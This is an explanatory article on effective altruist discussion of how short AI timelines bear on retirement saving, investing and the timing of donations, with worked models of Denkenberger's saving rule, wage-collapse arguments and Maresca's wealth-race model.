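# Saving, Investing and Donating Under Short AI Timelines: The Discussion in Effective Altruism

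## The question and the background it needs

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Some of its members expect transformative AI within ten years, and often within three. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These members have argued in forum posts, essays and podcasts about what someone who expects it that soon should do with savings and donations.

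A hypothetical 35-year-old engineer earns $120,000 a year, has $200,000 in a retirement account and has pledged a tenth of her income to charity. She thinks transformative AI may well arrive within five years, so her "AI timelines", the probabilities she gives to possible arrival dates, are short. She has to decide how much to save. She will not need the retirement account until the 2050s, and by then she may be dead, rich whatever she does now, or out of work and living on her savings. She also has to decide what to hold. An index fund is the usual choice, but she could buy shares in AI companies, and if she worked at a company that builds frontier AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, she would probably own lab equity (shares or options in the company). Some donors want such assets for "mission hedging", which means choosing investments that pay most in scenarios where their cause most needs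 money. Finally, she has to decide when to give. She could keep giving $12,000 a year, front-load by giving the next five years' donations ($60,000) now, or invest the money and give a larger sum later.

Her pledge is a common one in the movement. Members of Giving What We Can promise at least 10% of their income to charities they judge highly effective. Others go further and "earn to give", choosing a well-paid job so they can donate more. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that thousands of people had chosen careers partly on effective altruist grounds, some of them in finance so they could donate. Harris's summary of that paper lists the usual causes as global health and poverty, farmed animals, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

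Most of the discussion takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. It is a small part of what people on these sites write about money. Posts under the Forum's *Personal finance* tag deal mostly with tax, accounts and how much to give. The most upvoted is Julia Wise's *Still donating half* (December 2024), followed by Jeff Kaufman's *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (May 2026).

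The conventional advice predates the worry about AI. In *Should you wait to make a difference?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises readers to build a runway first, meaning enough savings to live without income for at least six months. They should then pay down expensive debt and save for retirement, typically 15% of income, while giving 1% to stay in the habit. The question of whether to give now or later arises only after that.

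### Giving now versus later, before AI

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for waiting in *If More Now, Less Later* (2013). Real interest rates tend to be positive, so a donor who invests until the end of her life can buy more help with the proceeds. One objection is that the benefits of help also grow, since a child who gets medicine or schooling today benefits for decades. Hanson answers that anyone who saves a dollar must expect its return to be worth more to her than spending it today, including all the later benefits of that spending. So unless the people a charity serves save nothing and borrow all they can, they would prefer the larger gift later.

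The very poor may often fit that exception. Hanson grants that a donor might do better to help now if the recipient borrows at a higher rate than the donor can earn, but adds that people in the same position will exist later too. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, uses the recipients' choice to argue against waiting. A donor with $10 billion could hand it over now as cash, and the recipients could invest it themselves at 7% and have $8.68 trillion by 2126. On this view, the donor has no special advantage in investing the money. If the recipients would rather spend it, they presumably need it now.

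Good opportunities may also disappear. Alexander (2013), in *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, reported a talk at which Hanson argued for waiting. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, replied that the world is running out of cheap ways to do good. Childhood vaccination was the most cost-effective way to give in the 1960s, but by 2013 about 80% of children were vaccinated and the rest were very hard to reach. Piper, writing for Vox, made the same point about individual charities, which treat the easy cases first. Hanson accepts both this and living in an unusual time of need or danger as sound reasons to give early. He adds that people who expect a catastrophe cannot argue that need is shrinking. Much of the later disagreement about AI is about whether the dangerous period has begun or is still to come.

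One reason to wait is that donors may learn more about where to give. In *Giving now vs. later* (2013), Paul Christiano, now better known for AI alignment research, wrote that he expected to learn so much that he would keep his money for later even if it earned no interest. He made an exception for research that produces this knowledge, since somebody has to fund it before others can learn from it.

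The first reason for giving sooner in Wise (2013), a summary also called *Giving now vs. later*, is what people now call value drift, in which a donor gradually loses the intention to give or comes to care about different things. Wise also pointed out that solving a problem early spares the people it would have hurt in the meantime. For example, eradicating smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have spared everyone who caught it in those ten years. Hurford (2013), in *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, added that visible giving recruits other donors, whose gifts may add up to more than an investment would have earned.

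A donor-advised fund addresses some of these worries. Money in the fund is irrevocably committed to charity but can be granted at any later time. Eva Vivalt, an economist who favours late spending, recommended giving to such a fund at once (2019), both to encourage others and because she might otherwise change her mind. The fund doesn't protect against extinction before the money is granted, and the donor can never use the money as runway.

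The economist Philip Trammell developed the case for waiting into what he calls patient philanthropy, under which a donor might invest for a century or more before spending. 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview with Trammell illustrates the scale with $1,000 growing at 5% a year, which becomes about $17 million in 200 years. The argument depends on the donor's patience as well as on compound interest, as *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) explains. (RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference", or impatience.) Suppose investments return 7% a year and the typical investor discounts her own future welfare by 2% a year simply because it is in the future. When she is indifferent between spending and saving, 5% of the return makes up for the rising cost of producing welfare, and the other 2% compensates her for waiting. A donor who does not mind waiting can use that 2% to do more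 good.

If investing to give later has a 2% annual edge over giving now, waiting fifty years multiplies the good done by more than two and a half. Waiting five years adds only about 10%, and a one-in-ten chance of never being able to give cancels that gain. Patient philanthropy therefore has little to offer somebody with short timelines unless AI changes investment returns or what money can do.

Alexander was early in asking how AI might affect the calculation. He expected a technological singularity, a runaway transformation driven by technology, within about a century. He compared giving $10,000 to Ethiopia in 2013 with investing it for fifty years and giving it then. If given at once, the money would grow with the economy at 5% and be worth $150,000 by 2063, after generous rounding. Invested at 7%, it would be worth $300,000. If the world ended before then, or no longer needed charity,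 the saver would lose whatever the early gift would have achieved by that point, about $60,000 on average. If p is the chance of either outcome, giving and saving break even when 60,000 × p = 150,000 × (1 − p), which makes p about 71%. The calculation favors saving for anyone who thinks the chance is lower. Alexander had hoped for the opposite answer and warned that the analysis was full of problems. The most serious one for this report is that the calculation considers only gifts to Ethiopia. It leaves out spending to influence the singularity, which Alexander himself had suggested might be an exceptionally good use of money, available only beforehand.

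### A rule for comparing the two

Most of these arguments fit into one inequality. Let R be the growth multiple on invested money, s the chance that the donor can still give usefully later, and v the value of a later dollar relative to one given today. A dollar given now does one unit of good. A dollar invested becomes R dollars, which with probability s reach a useful cause, where each does v units. Waiting wins if

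R × s × v > 1

Extinction and value drift lower s. Vanishing opportunities lower v, and learning raises it.

Suppose the engineer expects this year's $12,000 to grow tenfold, so that R = 10, and puts s at 0.6. Waiting gives her a 60% chance of $120,000, or $72,000 on average. If v = 0.1, perhaps because the decisive choices about AI are over by then, R × s × v is 0.6. Her later gift does as much good as $7,200 given today, so she should give now. If v = 0.25, the product is 1.5 and the later gift does as much good as $18,000 given today, so she should wait. Giving now and waiting are equally good at v = 1/6, and nobody can estimate v precisely enough to be confident whether it is above or below that.

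R = 10 is also a strong assumption, because it requires a return of about 58% a year for five years. At an ordinary 7%, R is only 1.4, and with the same s a later dollar would have to do about 1.2 times as much good as one given today. A commenter on *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* (2019), an early post connecting AI with the timing of gifts, described an intermediate case. In a gradual transition, the economy might double over four years and then begin to double every year. A donor who waited through the first doubling might have twice the money but only a year or two to spend it on AI safety. In that case R = 2, so s × v must exceed one half.

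Multiplying the average of R by the average of v gives the wrong answer when the two are correlated. For example, AI shares might either grow nineteenfold or stay flat, with equal chances, and money might be useless after the boom (v = 0) but keep half its value otherwise (v = 0.5). The averages are 10 and 0.25, which multiply to 2.5. The true average of R × v is 0.25, a tenth of that, because the shares grow only in the case where money does no good. A mission hedger hopes to hold investments that grow most in the cases where money does the most good.

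The other complication is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar given to a cause in the same period does less good than the one before. For a small donor, v is roughly fixed. A large foundation changes v by its own spending, so it will usually do better to spread its gifts over several years. It then has to decide how fast to spend down its endowment, which is the problem addressed by mathematical models of the spending rate.

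### Where timelines stand in late 2026

The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI now helps with the research. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

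That estimate led the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to change their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They describe an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes much faster.

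Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, reached a similar view, with a median for superintelligence perhaps in early 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both forecasts rely heavily on METR's report about a single company, and Jurkovic also contributed to METR's time-horizon update. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds inside its own company and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, wages and profits may change more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Still, the engineer's guess of five years is cautious compared with the AI Futures forecasts.

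### A short chronology

- February 2021: the 2019 post on slow takeoff gained updates from its author on AI investments. The Forum's reading list *Patient altruism* includes a paper by Trammell from the same year.
- 11 March 2025: MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.
- December 2025: Bouchard's objections to patient philanthropy appeared, and on the 30th Kaufman posted *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*.
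- 22 January 2026: Thomas Kwa posted *A sliding scale for donation percentage*.
- April 2026: the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- 26 May 2026: Kaufman posted *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*.
- 17 October 2026: the research group Forethought released *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, a podcast with MacAskill and Mia Taylor about giving during and after an intelligence explosion.
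- 27 October 2026: Gioino reported in Fortune that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not added to his retirement account in a decade.
- 5 to 20 November 2026: METR's two reports, the AI Futures forecast and Jurkovic's post came out.
- 18 November 2026: a LessWrong user, Annapurna, asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*
- 26 November 2026: Chen shared *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* for the Forum's Funding Strategy Week.

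## The case for saving less for retirement

Short timelines affect the engineer's retirement account more than the rest of her money, because she does not plan to withdraw from it until the 2050s. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who works at a non-profit on early detection of engineered pandemics, argued for putting less into such accounts.

Kaufman sees roughly three futures. AI may go very badly, making long-term savings mostly useless and leaving him wishing he had done more to prevent it. It may go very well and make the world so wealthy that he will not need the money. Or AI may turn out not to be "that big a deal", and the world will stay financially normal. His savings would improve his life only in the third case, and he thinks the chance of that is getting small. He and his wife, Julia Wise, had both been paying the maximum into their retirement accounts.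 He now thinks they should stop contributing and donate the money instead.

This argument does not depend on whether AI turns out well. Nate Soares, who expects it to turn out badly, has not added to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, in a decade. He opened it at Google before leaving in 2014. Gioino reports that when a podcast host asked Soares whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

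Those odds alone do not justify saving nothing. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of extinction within ten years still has a 45% chance, by their own estimate, of living longer, possibly in an ordinary economy. Saving nothing makes sense only if they also think that they are unlikely to need the money if they survive, or that they have a much better use for it now.

Elon Musk also told listeners of a podcast in January 2026 not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. He gave this advice because he expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, and living standards will no longer depend on wages or savings.

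Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, doubts that a household can plan on this. Robots may make apartment blocks cheaper to build, but rent near a school or workplace still depends on how many homes are there and how many people want them. Musk has also proposed a "universal high income", but a worker who expects to retire abroad cannot know which country would pay it to her. Varghese would save less once the cost of housing or care had fallen and stayed down, or once a dependable new income existed. Even if Musk is right about where the economy ends up, someone who retires before it gets there could still need savings.

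### The same futures, with the opposite conclusion

Eighteen months before his 2026 post, Kaufman used much the same scenarios to explain why he *was* saving for retirement. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he wrote that he could see serious changes coming within two to five years, but he was still saving and raising his children for the world of the recent past. His private choices would make little difference if everyone became rich or died, so he planned for the world in which those choices would matter. Earlier that year, in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), he had argued that people who avoided retirement accounts were often making a mistake. He thought even unusual optimists and pessimists had a large enough chance of wanting money at retirement to plan for it.

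Both conclusions start from the claim that savings matter only if the world stays normal. If the money has no other pressing use, even a small chance of a normal world is a reason to save. By 2026 Kaufman thought that chance was smaller, and he had come to see donations as very urgent.

Kaufman would also have enough money to live on if he turned out to be wrong. He calculated that after paying off the house the couple would have about $1 million left, which together with rent from part of the house would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax and expenses. A commenter on the Forum's copy of the post agreed with the decision, reasoning that a household that gives away 80% of its income while its net worth rises is already close to being able to retire. The engineer, who has $200,000, is not close to being able to retire.

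### Denkenberger's rule

Someone who thinks a normal future is unlikely but possible still has to decide how much to save. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (2025), David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, proposed that people estimate the probability, X%, that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and then save X% of what they would have saved in a normal world. For the engineer, saving 15% of income, which 80,000 Hours treats as typical, would mean $18,000 a year. If she sees a 20% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived when she retires, she would save $3,600 a year under this rule.

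How much a person should save depends more on the tail of their forecast than on its median. Two people may share a median of 2031 for the arrival of transformative AI, while one gives a 5% chance that it will not have arrived by 2055 and the other gives 30%. Under the rule, the second should save six times as much as the first. A commenter on tobyj's *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Forum post about worry over AI, regretted every payment into a pension after Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video model Sora came out. The commenter's median had moved less than the tail, which no longer stretched as far into the future.

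Denkenberger offered the rule as a compromise between saving nothing and saving more than usual, in a post he labelled an unpolished draft. He made an exception for people who expect AI to take over their jobs soon, because savings are worth more to them, though he suspected that being able to change direction quickly is worth even more. Generous matching contributions are also a reason to save more. His initial calculations suggested that people who want the same confidence of not running out of money should save somewhat more than X%. He accepted the lower figure because most effective altruists are fairly young and can revise their plans as they learn more.

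He recommended donating much of the freed money while it can still make a difference. He would not spend it on a bucket list, because most things on such a list will become cheaper and easier if transformative AI goes well.

In the comments, Vasco Grilo pointed to a financial life model by Joel Becker, and Denkenberger agreed that it was far better than his own rule. Dylan Richardson wanted to save even less than the rule allows. On a reductionist view of personal identity, only psychological continuity connects a person to her later self, so Richardson thinks that the more distant the retirement, the more saving for it is like saving for someone else's. Richardson would save for a retirement five or ten years away, but not for a later one.

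This argument would apply even without AI, and it is weaker than it first appears because effective altruists regularly spend money on strangers. Even if the engineer's seventy-year-old self is a stranger to her, that stranger may still need the money, although probably less than the people her donations already reach.

### Testing the rule

A small model shows when the rule works. Suppose the engineer divides an income of 1 between spending now and saving a share S for retirement, and that savings earn no interest. Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, so doubling her spending adds the same amount at any level. Let k be the weight she puts on retirement relative to the present, which depends mainly on how long each lasts, and let p be the chance that she will need the money. She chooses S to maximise

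log(1 − S) + p × k × log(S)

At the best S, moving another dollar in either direction gains her nothing. This means that 1/(1 − S) = pk/S, which gives

S = pk / (1 + pk)

In a normal world p = 1, and she saves k/(1 + k). Denkenberger multiplies that rate by p and gets pk/(1 + k). Whenever p is below 1, this is lower than the model's rate of pk/(1 + pk), because 1 + k is larger than 1 + pk.

| Weight on retirement (k) | Chance of needing it (p) | Normal saving rate | Denkenberger's rule | Model |
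|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |

The rule sets savings too low because it ignores the rise in present spending. With k = 1 and p = 0.2, it cuts her savings to a fifth of the normal amount, from 50% of income to 10%. Each dollar in retirement is then worth five times as much to her, but she has only a one-in-five chance of needing it, so on average the last dollar she saves is worth the same as in the normal plan. But she now spends 90% of her income instead of 50%, so the last dollar she spends today is worth only five-ninths of what it was. She should therefore save more, until the last dollar saved is worth as much as the last dollar spent, which happens when she saves 16.7% of her income.

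The gap between the model and the rule is small at ordinary saving rates. If the engineer's normal rate is 15% and p is 0.2, she would save about $4,100 a year under the model and $3,600 under the rule. Her uncertainty about X matters far more than this difference of about $500.

The gap disappears if she gives the freed money away, as Denkenberger recommends. Her own spending then stays the same, and a few thousand extra dollars will not noticeably lower the value of the next dollar to a charity. Each dollar she saves still means giving up the same value, so her savings should fall exactly in proportion to p. The rule is right for a small donor who gives away the difference, but it sets savings too low for someone who spends the difference on herself.

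A LessWrong commenter, lexande, worked out an example in which the cut should be much smaller. Alice has $5 million in savings and future income, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If she keeps to her plan, her expected utility is 82.5 on lexande's logarithmic scale. Spending $550,000 a year for five years and $50,000 a year after that would lower it to 79.4. The best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year afterwards, for an expected utility of 82.9.

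A 50% chance of doom thus reduces Alice's later spending by only 9%, and she gains very little from the perfect adjustment. If she overreacts, she loses about eight times as much as that adjustment would gain her. lexande concluded that giving up a steady level of spending is worthwhile only for people with very high confidence in very short timelines, and noted that the arithmetic is the same whether money stops mattering for good or bad reasons.

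Alice's adjustment is small because 45 of her 50 years come after the possible catastrophe. In the model, k is 9, and she should keep 82% of her money for later instead of the usual 90%. Denkenberger's rule, which he meant only for retirement, would have her keep 45%. The engineer's retirement is a much smaller part of her lifetime spending, so a low p justifies a much deeper cut in what she saves for it.

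The model and the rule also treat existing savings differently. Denkenberger scales down each year's contribution, whereas the model gives the total a person should have for retirement. Suppose the engineer earns $3.6 million over another thirty years of work. Ignoring interest, tax and raises, saving 15% would bring her $200,000 up to $740,000. With p at 0.2, the best total is about $175,000, or $148,000 if she donates the money she frees up by saving less. She already has more than either amount, so on these assumptions she should stop contributing, while a colleague with no savings should still contribute.

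That result assumes her odds stay constant for thirty years. If she stops saving for ten years and the world is still normal, p will have risen and she will have to start saving again. To reach the original $740,000, she would need to save 22.5% of her income for the remaining twenty years, and more to make up for the lost investment returns.

### Planning for the unlikely case

On the LessWrong thread that Annapurna started in November 2026, both early replies came from people who disagreed with saving less. One of them, Ustice, argued that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case a whole life lies ahead. The model partly supports this. A person with no other resources should save something at any p above zero, but she can save less than if she were certain to survive. The best rate in the table is 20% when survival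 is certain and 4.8% at p = 0.2.

A commenter on an earlier LessWrong thread, *Rational retirement plans* (2023), went further by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The commenter argued that even if AI kills everyone in 99% of worlds, you will experience only the other 1%, and in many of those worlds you will want money to live on. If that were right, the engineer could ignore the chance of extinction. But money she spends or gives today does good in all of those worlds, including the ones that later end, so her comparison has to include them.

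The person who started that thread had advised readers to plan only for the next twenty years, and suggested that after superintelligence a dollar might buy so much that $1 a month would cover everything a person needs. Several replies discussed what happens if this is wrong. "Reaching retirement age with no savings sucks pretty badly", one commenter wrote. The commenter thought short timelines could justify saving less, which would mean a slightly worse life in a future that seems unlikely, but probably couldn't justify saving nothing.

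The model already includes this asymmetry, since the logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero. In practice, a state pension, a paid-off house or the ability to keep working prevents spending from falling that far, and each makes it safer to save less. Kaufman deals with the danger separately, by saying that people should not give so much that they would be destitute if they turned out to be wrong. The engineer could do the same by first setting aside enough to avoid poverty, then applying Denkenberger's rule to whatever she would have saved beyond that.

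The asymmetry between saving too much and saving too little is weaker for a donor than for someone who thinks only of her own comfort. An ordinary saver who saves too much takes fewer holidays. If Kaufman is right that donations can now make a disaster less likely, a donor who saves too much also gives up some of her chance to prevent it.

Some people have made this bet before. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen 2026) quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. Ellsberg and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, were in their late twenties and did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Their odds may still have been reasonable even though the nuclear war they expected did not happen, but their access to intelligence estimates that the public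 lacked did not help them predict the outcome.

A saver who is right about the danger may still be wrong about its timing and empty her accounts too early. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a forecaster who bets heavily on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. Those years bring an economic boom instead, and the collapse comes in 2032, after the forecaster has lost the money.

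Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks AI will very likely kill everyone if somebody builds artificial general intelligence reasonably soon. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he told readers to keep saving "most (but not all)" of what they normally would. Some of his reasons concern life before any catastrophe. People who are unprepared for a normal future find this stressful, and they find it harder to admit they were wrong when the consequences would be worse. The benefits of spending more now also shrink quickly, and he thinks even a decade is long enough for people to feel the consequences.

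For similar reasons, Mowshowitz advised against taking on debt in the hope of never repaying it, except for mortgages. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it if the world still exists has to start preparing now, so the loan gives her little extra to spend. His advice on saving, though, depends partly on how likely a normal future is. He considered it plausible that AI would change relatively little within a lifetime, perhaps because developers ran out of training data or regulation held them back. A reader who now finds this much less plausible has reason to save less than he recommended, though the psychological reasons for saving still apply.

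### Futures that are neither normal nor utopian

Kaufman's argument assumes that savings are worthless in every future that AI transforms, but they might matter in some of the "weird futures" he describes, in which people are alive but things are not clearly good. For 2028, he gave these futures a probability of about 35%, compared with about 10% for disaster and 10% for a really good outcome, though he warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers.

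A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* described a scenario in which savings could keep someone alive. A company uses superintelligence and millions of robots to automate medical research, then sells cures for most diseases and for ageing. It can treat only a limited number of people at first, so it charges each patient a share of their wealth and ranks the waiting list by severity and wealth. This shortage might last one year or twenty. The engineer might also lose her wages well before AI makes anything she needs cheaper.

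Kaufman agrees that a bad future short of extinction is the largest risk to his plan, but he doubts that saving moderately more would help much in one. Scott Alexander thinks such outcomes are rare. His essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses the fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass" of people who failed to get rich in time. He calls the futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance. He jokes that even in those futures, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

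StanislavKrym, the other commenter on Annapurna's thread, took the underclass more seriously but still saw no reason to save less, arguing that someone who expects an underclass should try to stay out of it or stop it from emerging.

Savings could also be worth far more in a transformed world than in a normal one. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* would rather have $1 million in 2040 than $1,000 today, if investments grow that fast and there are better things to buy by then. The commenter was unsure whether capital would still be worth anything, and claimed only that spending now is not obviously better. Denkenberger also expects savings to grow rapidly during the transition while living costs fall, which makes it more attractive to save at least something but also means that a small amount may be enough. He answered the suggestion that savers might one day buy galaxies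 by saying that reducing existential risk does many orders of magnitude more good, at least for an altruist.

Because savings could matter in these futures, X in his rule should be the chance that the engineer will need her savings, which is higher than the chance that transformative AI has not arrived. Suppose her timelines stay the same, with a 20% chance of a normal world, but she thinks savings would matter in a quarter of the futures that AI transforms. X then rises from 20% to 40%, and under the rule she would save $7,200 a year instead of $3,600. With the same timelines, if savings mattered in all of the weird futures, and these made up the same share of transformed worlds as in Kaufman's forecast for 2028, X would be about 71% and she would save nearly $12,800 a year.

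## The case for saving more because wages may fall

The engineer earns $120,000 a year and has $200,000 saved, so her ability to work is worth far more to her than her savings. If AI takes over her job before it makes food and housing cheap, she will have to live on the savings. Some people with short timelines therefore think she should save more. One of them is Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who wrote *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Todd expects wages to collapse and advises building up significant savings as a buffer.

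### Why wages might fall

Automation has not had this effect so far. According to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, workers receive about 60% of all income, and the owners of buildings, machines and companies receive the rest. The workers' share has stayed near that level through the Industrial Revolution and since.

The research group Epoch AI explains why AGI could be different in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. The argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

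Y = A × L^a × K^b

L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b add up to at most 1. A worker's wage is what one more worker adds to output, and this shrinks as L grows. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and AI workers as good as humans make the workforce a hundred times larger while capital and technology stay the same. Wages would then fall by 84%, cutting the engineer's pay to about $19,000.

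More capital or better technology could prevent this fall in wages. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages return to their old level, unless something else, such as land, is in short supply. A sixfold improvement in technology would offset nearly all of the fall. Epoch AI therefore calls the argument plausible but not airtight. In this example, human and AI labour together still earn 60% of all income, but AIs do 99% of the work and their owners receive the pay for it.

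### L Rudolf L's argument

The best-known essay on what would follow is L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He argues that money is limited in what it can buy today because a rich person who wants something done has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. A talented AI can be copied, so anyone with enough computing power could have the best researcher in the world. Money would then buy more than it does now, and a person's own abilities would count for less.

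Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country has needed educated and reasonably prosperous workers to become rich and powerful, and those workers could go on strike. A state whose economy and army run on AI wouldn't need them. It might still pay a universal basic income, but people would have little leverage if it stopped.

Poor people would find it harder to become rich. Founding a company is one of the main ways to do so today, but an investment fund could use AI to start hundreds of companies without human founders. L Rudolf L also doubts that governments would reduce the inequality. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that traces large past reductions to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Without one of these, people who own a lot when AI replaces labour would keep their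 advantage permanently. The best case he imagines is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position.

He did not mean this as financial advice. He wrote that he would be sad if a reader responded by taking a job in quantitative finance, because he thinks the years before AGI are an unusually good time to do something ambitious. Many readers still took the essay as a reason to save.

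### Runway, position and later giving

People who argue for higher savings often combine three aims: getting through a period without work, securing a lasting place in an economy where most income comes from capital, and giving more later. How much the engineer should save and which assets she should hold depend on which of these aims she cares about.

A fairly small sum helps cover a temporary loss of wages. A worker who lives on $60,000 a year and saves an extra $24,000 a year for five years would have another $120,000, ignoring investment returns. That is enough for two years without a wage. If she lost her job and cheap goods or state support arrived about two years later, the extra money could make a great difference to her. It would help much less if she never worked again and no support came. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* thinks most readers will not have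 time before AGI to save enough to live on.

Some people want to use AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs. A computer science student, commenting on Denkenberger's post about retirement, plans to buy them as soon as he has money to save, because he expects them to rise if AI makes it hard for him to find work. Someone replied that this was reasonable but suggested some diversification. The shares would not protect him if AI left him without work while competition kept AI companies' profits low, or if a recession left him unemployed and halved the shares' value. Someone who may need the money within months should keep at least part of it in something safer.

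The same $120,000 would barely change the engineer's long-term share of wealth. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay put the world's wealth at $500 trillion. Her extra savings would be about one four-billionth of that. The commenter on *Eleven practical ways* doubted that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 when AI takes off would measurably change the share of resources beyond the solar system that a person or their descendants got.

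Saving to give later is different, because a small donor can do good without owning a noticeable share of the economy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a biologist who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge asked whether short timelines meant giving quickly. One commenter replied that AI might displace most workers while raising returns on capital. Someone who saved now could then have much more to give, when billions of people might be out of work and without savings.

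A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay compared saving with giving to AI safety now. A person with $1 million owns two billionths of the world's wealth. If she invests well, and few other rich people share her concern for strangers and future generations, her influence on the causes she cares about might be more than ten times that share. The commenter estimated that saving the money would be better if donating it reduced existential risk by less than about one in 100 million. But if $10 billion spent on AI safety reduces the risk by one percentage point, $1 million reduces it by one in a million, and giving now is about a hundred times better. These are rough guesses, and the commenter thought other reasonable guesses could favour saving.

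### A model of the race to save

Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled what would happen if everyone expected their wealth to determine their later income. In his model, AI takes over all human labour as soon as transformative AI arrives. The total amount of labour stays the same, but wages now go to whoever controls the AI workers. A household with wealth k, in an economy where the average is K, receives a share proportional to

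(k/K)^λ

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share, so no labour income shifts between households. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour.

Suppose every household has $200,000 and only the engineer saves another $18,000, or 9%. At λ = 1, her income from AI labour is 9% higher than everyone else's from then on. At λ = 4 it is 41% higher, and at λ = 0 it is no higher. If every household saves the extra $18,000, they all give up spending but nobody's share changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

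The race raises interest rates. In the model, only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so a household that lends its money instead gives up part of that share and demands a higher rate to compensate. Maresca calculated first-year rates under two sets of timelines, one based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on forecasts from the site Metaculus. The Metaculus timelines gave more weight to early dates.

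| Effect of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1. The return on using capital in production falls at the same time, because households build up so much capital.

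The model also helps explain why people with the same timelines disagree about saving. At λ = 0, households expect to be much richer soon, so they spend more now and even run down their capital for the first five to twelve years. At λ = 1, they start by saving about 80% of income, which for the engineer would be $96,000 a year. The difference comes entirely from whether wealth when AI arrives determines later income.

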